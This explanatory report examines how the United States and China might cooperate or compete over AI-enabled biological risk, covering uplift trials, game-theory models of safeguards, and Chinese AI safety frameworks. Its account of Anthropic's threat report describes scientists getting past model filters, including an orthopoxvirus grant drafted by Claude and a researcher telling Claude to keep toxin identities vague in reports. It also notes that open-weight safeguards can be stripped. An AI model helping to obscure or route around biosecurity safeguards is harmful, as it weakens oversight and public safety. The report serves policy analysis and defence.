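# Cooperation and competition between major powers over AI-enabled biological risk

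## What is AI-enabled biological risk, and why does it concern rival powers?

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence systems help cause a harmful biological event, through deliberate misuse or an honest mistake. The event could be a poisoning with a toxin, the release of a known disease or, at worst, a pandemic caused by an organism not found in nature. The danger is hard to isolate because biology is dual-use, meaning that its tools and findings serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Researchers already use the same AI systems to look for drugs and vaccines.

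Contagious disease also crosses borders. Covid-19 had reached nearly every country by March 2020. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, put the estimated death toll at nearly 29 million. The United States and China lead in AI and biotechnology, and are rivals in both. An outbreak that began with an attack or a leak in one country would probably spread to the other. Each must decide whether to cooperate on this danger, compete, or do some of both.

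### State programmes, accidents and non-state actors

Governments can pay for laboratories, trained staff and secrecy over decades, as the Soviet Union did on an enormous scale. CNAS nevertheless judged in 2024 that states were unlikely to mount large biological attacks in the near term. The weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, and the disease may spread back to the attacker's own soldiers and citizens. AI could weaken that restraint by helping a weapons programme predict an agent's effects or confine them to one region or population, which would make the weapon more useful to a government. CNAS called such capabilities speculative. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, rates targeted designs as feasible but still technically difficult. In the nearer term, AI could speed up the ordinary research of a programme that already has experts.

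Biological harm can also come from accidents. CNAS argued that policymakers have long underrated the danger from the routine work of well-meaning scientists, even as high-risk laboratories grew in number and dangerous incidents became more frequent. AI could add to this danger by automating laboratories, which would then be prone to the same failures as other complex automated systems. It could also lead researchers to promising medicines that have unexpected harmful effects. Companies and countries competing for the profits of AI-driven biotechnology may put speed before safety. CNAS thought this pressure was particularly acute in China, though its position as an American institute writing for American policymakers may have influenced its judgement.

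Non-state actors, meaning people or groups acting without a government, such as terrorist groups or lone attackers, have tried biological attacks many times. They have had limited success because living agents are difficult to make and use. But the difficulty can be overcome, as letters carrying deadly anthrax spores to US lawmakers and media offices showed in the weeks after 11 September 2001. AI might supply some of the missing knowledge, above all by helping a beginner work out why an experiment failed. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in October 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on bioweapons was "not yet realised", but that he gave it more weight than any other misuse of AI, according to LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. Police in India have investigated a suspected plot to make the toxin ricin, in which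 a doctor and others allegedly consulted chatbots. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article drawing on The Guardian, notes that it remains unclear whether the answers helped them.

Both the remedies and the politics depend on the source of the risk. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, whereas a state programme mostly has to be deterred, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything from a terrorist with a contagious virus, but each suspects the other of running a state programme. An accidental leak would harm both countries, but the one where it happened would have reasons to keep quiet about it.

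### Chatbots, biological design tools and the laboratory

In this field, people use "AI" for two quite different kinds of system, general chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. They can summarise papers, explain a method or suggest why it went wrong. Developers can turn a language model into an AI agent by giving it software to operate and letting it carry out a task over many steps. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or organisms. Its output is typically a molecular structure or a genetic sequence. AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts how biological molecules fit together, and Evo 2 models sequences on the scale of whole genomes.

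Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have used the AI design tools Evo 1 and Evo 2 to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became viruses that infected and killed the bacterium *E. coli*, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the US research institute RAND, treats the experiment as a warning but notes that these viruses infect bacteria, not people. The experiment does not show that anyone could do the same with a human virus.

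Roughly speaking, a chatbot could increase the number of people able to attempt something dangerous, and a design tool could increase what the most skilled people are able to make. This distinction is weakening, because an agent can operate a design tool for a user who doesn't understand it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that the combination may have capabilities that testers would miss if they examined each system alone. Design tools also need less computing power than the leading chatbots. The Hindustan Times reports that a relatively lightweight model, trained further on good biological data, can design new viruses that infect bacteria. A country that leads in advanced chips therefore has less control over design tools than over chatbots.

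A biological design made with AI cannot infect anyone until someone builds it. The Belfer Center describes AI-enabled biotechnology as three layers: AI models make predictions and designs, biological data make those designs useful, and manufacturing turns them into physical products. Building an organism means obtaining and assembling the genetic material, growing the organism and testing whether the prediction was right. Making a weapon also requires producing it in quantity, storing it and spreading it, and each of these steps can fail. The need for laboratories, equipment and trained people remains an obstacle, though the Belfer Center considers it a weaker one than before. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments for customers, let people buy skills they lack, and some suppliers of custom DNA do not check orders and customers before shipment (synthesis screening).

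Much of the remaining obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing laboratory work rather than reading about it. Whether AI can replace this knowledge is an empirical question.

### How strong is the evidence of uplift?

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Tests of a model's answers give only indirect evidence of uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people in a laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading language models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus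 from a known genetic sequence. The language models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers.

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

This is weaker reassurance than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Participants with AI did better on most of the individual measures. They succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored.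 A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the team built after seeing how few people had finished, estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. The trial therefore makes a very large average effect unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025, but a modest effect is still quite possible.

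The trial's design also differs from a real attack in ways that could overstate or understate the risk. Participants had an equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, and they never had to join the tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. But the models are now old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case.

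*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a joint analysis of the same trial by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that the models' errors, and not only clumsy technique, held the AI group back. Rodriguez and colleagues went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on a task that began at the computer, with choosing which supplied pieces of DNA to use. The original coding credited 56 people in the AI group with the right choice, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone to the bench with the right pieces and a workable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. That rate probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with a correct plan, since the people who got the plan right may have been more able anyway. The paper also reports that models from 2026 no longer make several of those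 errors. The researchers tested the models' advice but not people using it, so their work gives a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial but does not measure any.

Developers are no longer waiting for such a measurement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, states that the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer give this assurance for its current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September describes one model that the company released in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has added restrictions on dual-use biology, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. According to an outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* ("CB" stands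 for chemical and biological), Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known weapons. The company still had to judge whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up. The reviewers knew of no new automated test for that question since May 2026, and they urged Anthropic to run more trials with people and to bring in outsiders. Anthropic makes these classifications as a precaution, because it is no longer willing to rule out such capabilities, and they do not demonstrate uplift.

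The threat report also contains five cases of actual use, all of them involving working scientists:

- A platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic offers no service sent a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have enhanced the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, and would have taken place at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the request.
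- A researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters confined this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company rated the help as mainly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the filters let it through.
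- A state-supported project built a catalogue of venom molecules, and software to optimise them, with painkillers as its declared purpose. Some of the molecules could also paralyse.
- A researcher in a national programme redesigned toxins and told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. It chose these cases because they were notable, and it withheld the countries and institutions, so outsiders must rely on the company's account for the details. A 30-day sweep of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the cases show that state-linked scientists doing sensitive work want American AI models enough to get around the restrictions on them. It is less clear how much the models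 add to that work. Anthropic describes contributions ranging from tidying documents to real acceleration of research.

Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI used in this way amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it. Digi24 reports that experts generally hold this view, under which well-equipped organisations are a more immediate worry than amateurs. AI agents could also start dangerous work unasked, but Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an agent has ever begun a biological weapons project by itself.

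AI's effect on relations between rivals depends greatly on whose ability to cause biological harm it increases most. The United States and China face a common threat if novices gain most, but each has more reason to worry about the other's laboratories if the main beneficiaries are expert teams with government money.

### What the treaty bans, and the choice

International law already covers weapons of this sort. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering such agents. The United States, China and Russia are all members. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms. Whether a laboratory may keep an agent depends on the purpose,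 so it may keep a lethal bacterium to develop a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty makes no exception for agents designed by computer.

Nathan Paxton, writing in *Trump-Xi Summit* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, observes that the use of a dual-use biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent. This is the main reason Russia matters to the subject. The Soviet Union joined the BWC but still ran a vast biological weapons programme. Its organisation Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The treaty has no verification system that might have exposed the programme. Russia trails the United States and China in AI, but the US State Department has voiced concern about possible biological weapons capabilities there, as it has about China, Iran and North Korea.

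The United States and China are central to this problem because so much of the relevant technology is theirs. Even Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million of government money, relies on up to £200 million in commitments from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. A safeguard in one country is much less useful if an attacker can use a comparable model from the other, particularly an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter.

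Cooperation would include warning each other of threats and agreeing on common safeguards, while competition would mean keeping a technological lead, denying the rival access to the technology, and relying on defences and deterrence. The Belfer Center leans towards competition. It wants safeguards, but argues that the United States must preserve its advantage because it cannot assume that rivals will accept the same ethical limits. Paxton sees a danger in this approach because leaders tend to assume the worst about a rival. China might see its exclusion from powerful AI as a threat, and then also revise its view of American intentions in biology. This would be a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Paxton bases this possibility on international relations theory, and does not claim that China has already drawn this conclusion.

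The remaining option is for rival powers to work together against terrorists and accidents while competing over technology and deterring each other's possible weapons programmes. These areas are hard to separate because a military laboratory could also use knowledge of how an AI model could help a terrorist make a pathogen. A government that shares such knowledge has to trust the recipient or find a way of sharing that does not depend on trust.

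## When does it pay rivals to cooperate on a shared danger?

How much two rival governments need to trust each other depends on what each could gain by breaking its word. One way to work this out is with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. Rivals who face the same danger may be playing quite different games, and a policy that works well in one can fail in another.

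### The basic games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND in 1950, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon recount in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In the game, the police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal brings a lighter sentence whatever the other suspect does, so both betray, and both do worse than if they had stayed silent. Reassurance doesn't help, because a suspect who is certain the other will stay silent still gains by betraying. Cooperation requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty for betrayal.

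Cooperation is easier to achieve in the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Only doubt about what the other will do keeps the hunters from pursuing the stag together, so reassurance can be enough.

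Sometimes a government faces no dilemma, because reducing the danger is worthwhile whatever its rival does. Repairing a leaking laboratory, for example, may save the country more than it costs, even if the rival leaves its own laboratory unrepaired and the country is less safe as a result.

### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers. Two states, A and B, each choose to safeguard against a biological catastrophe or to neglect the danger. Each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, wherever it began, and safeguarding costs a state *c* units. A state's expected loss is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by 100, plus *c* if it safeguards.

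Suppose each state that fails to safeguard adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, so that the chance is 1% if both states safeguard, 2% if only one does and 3% if neither does. Each state's safeguards then reduce its own expected damage by one unit, whatever the other state does, so they are worth having if they cost 0.5 units. In the tables, each cell gives A's expected loss and then B's, so smaller numbers are better.

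**Risks add up, safeguards cost 0.5: safeguarding is best regardless**

| | B safeguards | B neglects |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguards** | 1.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2 |
| **A neglects** | 2, 2.5 | 3, 3 |

A should safeguard whatever B does, because safeguarding reduces A's loss from 2 to 1.5 if B safeguards and from 3 to 2.5 if B neglects. B should likewise safeguard whatever A does.

Now let the safeguards cost 1.5 and leave the risks as they were.

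**Risks add up, safeguards cost 1.5: a prisoner's dilemma**

| | B safeguards | B neglects |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguards** | 2.5, 2.5 | 3.5, 2 |
| **A neglects** | 2, 3.5 | 3, 3 |

A now does better by neglecting safeguards, whatever B does, because it would give up 1.5 to reduce its own loss by only 1. The same is true for B, so both neglect safeguards and lose 3 each, when they would have lost only 2.5 each if both had safeguarded. They end up worse off because neither has a reason to count the 1 unit that its safeguards would save the other.

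The result changes again if the danger is nearly as great when one power lacks safeguards as when both do. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% if both safeguard, 2.8% if only one does and 3% if neither does, and safeguards still cost 1.5.

**One gap is nearly as bad as two, safeguards cost 1.5: an assurance game**

| | B safeguards | B neglects |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguards** | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.3, 2.8 |
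| **A neglects** | 2.8, 4.3 | 3, 3 |

Each state does best by matching the other. If B adopts safeguards, A loses 2.5 by adopting them too and 2.8 by neglecting them, so A has no reason to cheat. If B neglects them, A's safeguards are almost wasted, and A does better to save the money.

Which game the states are playing depends on how their risks combine and how much safeguards cost. When risks add up, a safeguard that costs less than 1 is worth adopting whatever the other state does, one that costs between 1 and 2 creates a prisoner's dilemma, and one that costs more than 2 isn't worth having even if both states adopt it. When one gap is nearly as bad as two, a safeguard is worth adopting regardless only if it costs less than 0.2, and one that costs between 0.2 and 1.8 creates an assurance game. A safeguard that costs 0.5 is therefore worth adopting regardless in the first case, but in the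 second only if a state trusts the other to adopt it too.

The cost of safeguards also affects how much trust an assurance game requires. In the last table, A should safeguard only if it thinks B is more than about 81% likely to do so. If safeguards cost 0.5, a 19% chance would be enough.

How countries' risks combine probably depends on the source of the danger. Laboratory accidents in two countries are largely separate events, so their risks roughly add up. A terrorist, however, can look for the country with the laxer rules. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, makes this point about custom DNA, where one careless supplier can defeat everyone else's precautions.

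In the opposite case, one state's effort protects both almost completely, as a shared vaccine might. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% if both states safeguard, 1.2% if only one does and 3% if neither does, and safeguarding has a cost of 1.5. Each state then does best to neglect when its rival safeguards and to safeguard when its rival neglects, so each would like the other to be the one that safeguards. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

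### Contingent and demonstrated cooperation

Two ways of cooperating correspond roughly to these games. In contingent cooperation, as ChinaTalk uses the term, each side acts only because the other has promised to act too. Arms control is the usual example, since a state that limits its weapons while its rival secretly cheats ends up weaker. In demonstrated cooperation, each side takes steps it wants to take anyway and shows the other that it has taken them. ChinaTalk's example is synthesis screening, on the grounds that neither government wants a pandemic to start inside its borders.

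Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, favours something close to demonstrated cooperation. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he calls it "AI safety in parallel". He expects the most important decisions to come from within each country, out of national and political self-interest. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and would treat one as a bonus.

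Sheehan still sees a use for talks. The two governments could compare ways of testing models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, and explain their safeguards. Without any such information, leaders on each side will assume that the other has given up on safety to win. American officials could not simply believe Beijing when it says it takes a risk seriously. But Sheehan thinks that a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a problem, and that this is useful evidence when combined with a cold look at that side's interests. He would refuse if China offered safety measures in exchange for looser American export controls on chips, because a government that adopts safeguards as a concession is likely to do so half-heartedly.

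This approach suits measures that benefit each state whatever the other does, since neither needs a promise. It can also help in an assurance game, because evidence that B has safeguards raises A's confidence, perhaps enough for A to act. It helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where A prefers to go without safeguards even when it knows that B has them. Parallel action would also leave some worthwhile measures undone. In the worked example, when risks add up, a safeguard that costs 1.5 benefits both states if both adopt it, but neither will adopt it out of self-interest alone. Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

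ChinaTalk expects repeated demonstrations to build enough trust for harder, contingent agreements. One of the harder problems is catching a buyer who splits a dangerous order among suppliers in different countries, which governments may be able to do only by sharing information. Trust could make an agreement to share information easier to negotiate, but if a government can gain by cheating, the agreement also needs consequences for cheating.

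Those consequences can come from repetition. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma above every year, and that each will drop its safeguards for good if the other does. A state that cheats saves 0.5 in the first year and loses 0.5 in every later year, so it does better to keep its word if next year's losses matter to it at least half as much as this year's. This reasoning fails if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so the threat of punishment also fails in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The reasoning also fails if a state cannot tell that its rival has cheated. Even when the threat works, carrying it out would raise the risk of a catastrophe for both states and every other country.

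### The security dilemma and relative gains

A state may misjudge which game its rival is playing, and a security dilemma can make the mistake worse. When the rival responds to the state's defensive steps, the state takes the response as proof that it was right to worry, and does more. This can happen even if neither state wants a conflict. Abraham and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. Both states might be in an assurance game and prefer mutual restraint, but each prepares for a rival that would exploit its restraint.

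One remedy is to make military activity easier to recognise. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose this for AI in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Instead, they would have a group of leading states and companies enforce visible differences between civilian and military AI, such as watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. The equivalent for dual-use biological design tools is less clear.

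Cooperation can also fail because states care about relative gains, meaning how well they do compared with a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this in a formula. A state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. A state that pauses to make its AI safer falls behind if the other carries on. If safety work slows the growth of capability, the formula implies that both states will reduce safety to the lowest level they can tolerate. That conclusion depends heavily on the formula having no term for the damage an unsafe system might do. Without such a term, a state that followed the formula would have no reason to value safety in the first place.

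The worked example does include the damage, but concern for relative gains can still prevent cooperation. In the first table, safeguards cost 0.5 and are worthwhile whatever the other state does. A's safeguards save each state one unit. If A counts every unit that B saves as a loss of ψ to itself, its net gain from safeguarding is 1 − 0.5 − ψ, which is negative when ψ exceeds 0.5. If both states reason this way and ψ is between 0.5 and 1, the easy choice becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disease is unchanged.

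How much this matters depends on the safeguard. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. ChinaTalk argues that checking DNA orders does not slow AI companies and barely slows biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years. Rivals should therefore find it easier to agree to secure the supply of biological materials than to hold back their AI models.

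### RAND's models of the AI race

Most formal models of this rivalry are about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most or all of the mental work that matters to an economy or an army. They include biological misuse as one of the harms that a race might cause.

Abraham and colleagues assume two identical countries, each of which chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a reward *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer the same harm *H*, which could include the use of AI to make biological weapons. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability *x*, below one half, of developing AGI first. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 −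 *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain from accelerating is greater than the shared harm, *H*, and an assurance game if it is smaller. Suppose that arriving first is worth 100 more than arriving second, and that a cautious country has a 30% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating against a cautious rival then raises a country's chance of arriving first from 50% to 70%, a gain of 20. If the shared harm is 15, both countries race. If it is 25, mutual caution is stable. Even then, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it will suffer the harm either way and accelerating improves its chance of arriving first.

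This last result depends on the model's assumption that one accelerating country causes all the harm and a second adds none, which is an extreme version of one gap being nearly as bad as two. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. If each country's acceleration added half of the harm *H*, for instance, it would no longer be an assurance game. Whatever its rival did, each country would accelerate if the gain was more than half of *H* and hold back if it was less.

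In a model of a race that continues until someone develops AGI, cooperation is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, if a cautious approach brings large benefits in the meantime, and if developing AGI first brings only a modest advantage. These conditions seem somewhat more favorable to cooperation on biological safeguards than on AGI, because safeguards bring benefits every year and no single discovery would end the need for them.

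*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, presents a gloomier model, with the United States and China as the two players. In the simplest version, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but each side has reason to sabotage the other, so both do. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that could follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete, even repetition, which can support cooperation in the standard theory. Conditions for cooperation appear when Root adds risks that accumulate, including misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. Even then, the model supports only the possibility of cooperating to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

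The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how accumulated risk can have this effect. In a single round of that game, unsafe development earns a player more whatever the other does, and two unsafe players earn 2 points each while two safe players earn 1 each. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play adds to a player's chance of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect about 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. The unsafe pair therefore does worse once the chance of disaster passes about 13%. The players then face a dilemma, because unsafe play is still tempting in each round.

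Other researchers think the AI race is already an assurance game. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race for it to increase the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank mutual restraint as the best outcome for each side, followed by racing alone, racing together and, last, holding back alone. They get this ranking by raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they believe deterrence and cooperation can limit the dangers. Someone who doubts that cooperation would work could keep the value at 3.

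*Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025), by RAND's Michael Chase and William Marcellino, relies on judgement instead of a payoff table. It takes strategic rivalry and mutual suspicion as given and examines five security problems that AGI could create. It concludes that competition is likely to sharpen, but that the United States and China will both want to avoid a war caused by misunderstanding, and that neither can single-handedly manage the danger of rogue actors developing new weapons of mass destruction. Some cooperation would probably leave both better off, but it will not arise by itself, so the paper calls for "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort" (quoted in RAND's newsletter *Reducing AI Risks*, 2025).

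RAND's researchers differ on what should follow. Root's simplest model leads to sabotage, while Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prioritize measures that would help it avoid disaster whatever course AI takes. The first table includes safeguards of this kind.

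### How well do the models fit real governments?

All of these models treat a country as a single actor with one set of preferences, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes governments that are much less unified. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in testing advanced AI models than any other part of the US government, but it cannot stop a company from releasing one. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days. In China, several ministries, the security services and the army all have a stake in the subject, and no agency has clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced AI models. Asia Society concludes that the two leaders' endorsement creates a channel for talks but not a lasting process. A government might therefore break a promise because none of its agencies could carry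 it out, and its rival might well mistake the failure for cheating.

People inside one government also disagree about the payoffs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about the arrival of AGI in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. Specialists disagree about the payoffs too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because prolonged uncertainty about a rival's progress invites miscalculation. Miles Brundage sees the race's speed as the danger, because it rewards companies and countries for cutting corners.

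Small disagreements can change the outcome. Suppose that, in the first table, B puts the loss from a catastrophe at 40 instead of 100. Safeguards that cost 0.5 units would then save B only 0.4, so B would neglect them while A still thought them clearly worthwhile. Abraham and colleagues list unequal payoffs and differing perceptions among their model's omissions. The finish line may also be unclear. CNAS (2026) warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither a single event nor an observable one, which would make it hard for either government to know what stage of the race it was in.

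The models are also easier to apply to terrorism and accidents than to state weapons programmes. In the worked example, a state that neglects its safeguards saves some money, but a catastrophe hurts both states equally. A state that secretly builds a biological weapon, however, hopes to gain at its rival's expense. If its leaders consider such weapons too unpredictable to use, they will not build them, whatever the rival does. If they would build one only because they feared the rival already had, they are in an assurance game. If AI made the weapons precise enough to be useful, the result could be a prisoner's dilemma. According to a policy brief from Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, the BWC does little to change that calculation because past violations have gone unpunished.

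James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers the spread of such weapons to individuals and small groups a greater threat than war between great powers, because he expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. Rivals' interests overlap most in preventing that spread. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the most manageable early subject for technical talks, since neither country wants dangerous capabilities to reach third parties. But a government could run a secret weapons programme and still sincerely want DNA suppliers to turn terrorists away, so its rival would learn very little about its military laboratories from its cooperation against terrorists.

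## How do the United States and China guard their AI models against biological misuse?

Developers can guard a model against biological misuse by removing dangerous material from its training data and training it to refuse certain requests. Once people are using the model, developers can also run classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, check who their customers are, and close suspicious accounts. Refusal training is a model-level safeguard because it changes the model. Classifiers and account checks are system-level safeguards, which work only while the developer controls the system.

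### Chinese guidance and binding rules

China's fullest official treatment of AI misuse is an advisory document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, has published a version every September since 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0, from 2025, as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The drafters of version 2.0 feared that extremists and terrorists could learn about biological and other weapons from AI, partly because some systems look up documents as they answer. According to China Daily, they warned that such people might even "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" the weapons.

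The Chinese document proposed keeping sensitive data about these weapons out of training. For open-weight models, it offered little beyond a call to assess more thoroughly how a model's flaws spread to others built on it. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, but thought it significant that such an authoritative document discussed the danger at all.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework says that the developer of a closed model designs its safety mechanisms alone, and that outsiders can hardly audit them. It also says that users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. TC260 calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic AI risks, but its list of dangers is very broad and includes other countries' export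 controls. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, concludes that Washington and Beijing would enter negotiations with different definitions of the threat.

China's binding rules mostly concern AI services that companies offer to the public. After issuing rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to add more binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer write that the main purpose of the binding rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Companies must test their services before launch, but the requirements have not consistently covered biology. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that a 2024 TC260 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons,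 but a later draft dropped the reference.

Chinese guidance can become binding quite quickly. Four months after the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards for carrying it out. Tech Jacks Solutions' *TC260 National AI Standards* reports that a standard on labelling AI-generated content became mandatory in September 2025, though three related standards are only recommended. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China is now drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. This could matter for biology because agents can run design tools.

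Testing has lagged behind these plans. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still needed regular professional testing of models' guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). An expert from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

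Chinese researchers had already gone further than the regulations. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of 18 models in seven risk areas: cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each area the researchers considered where people would use a model, who might cause harm with it, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. They set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for more serious danger.

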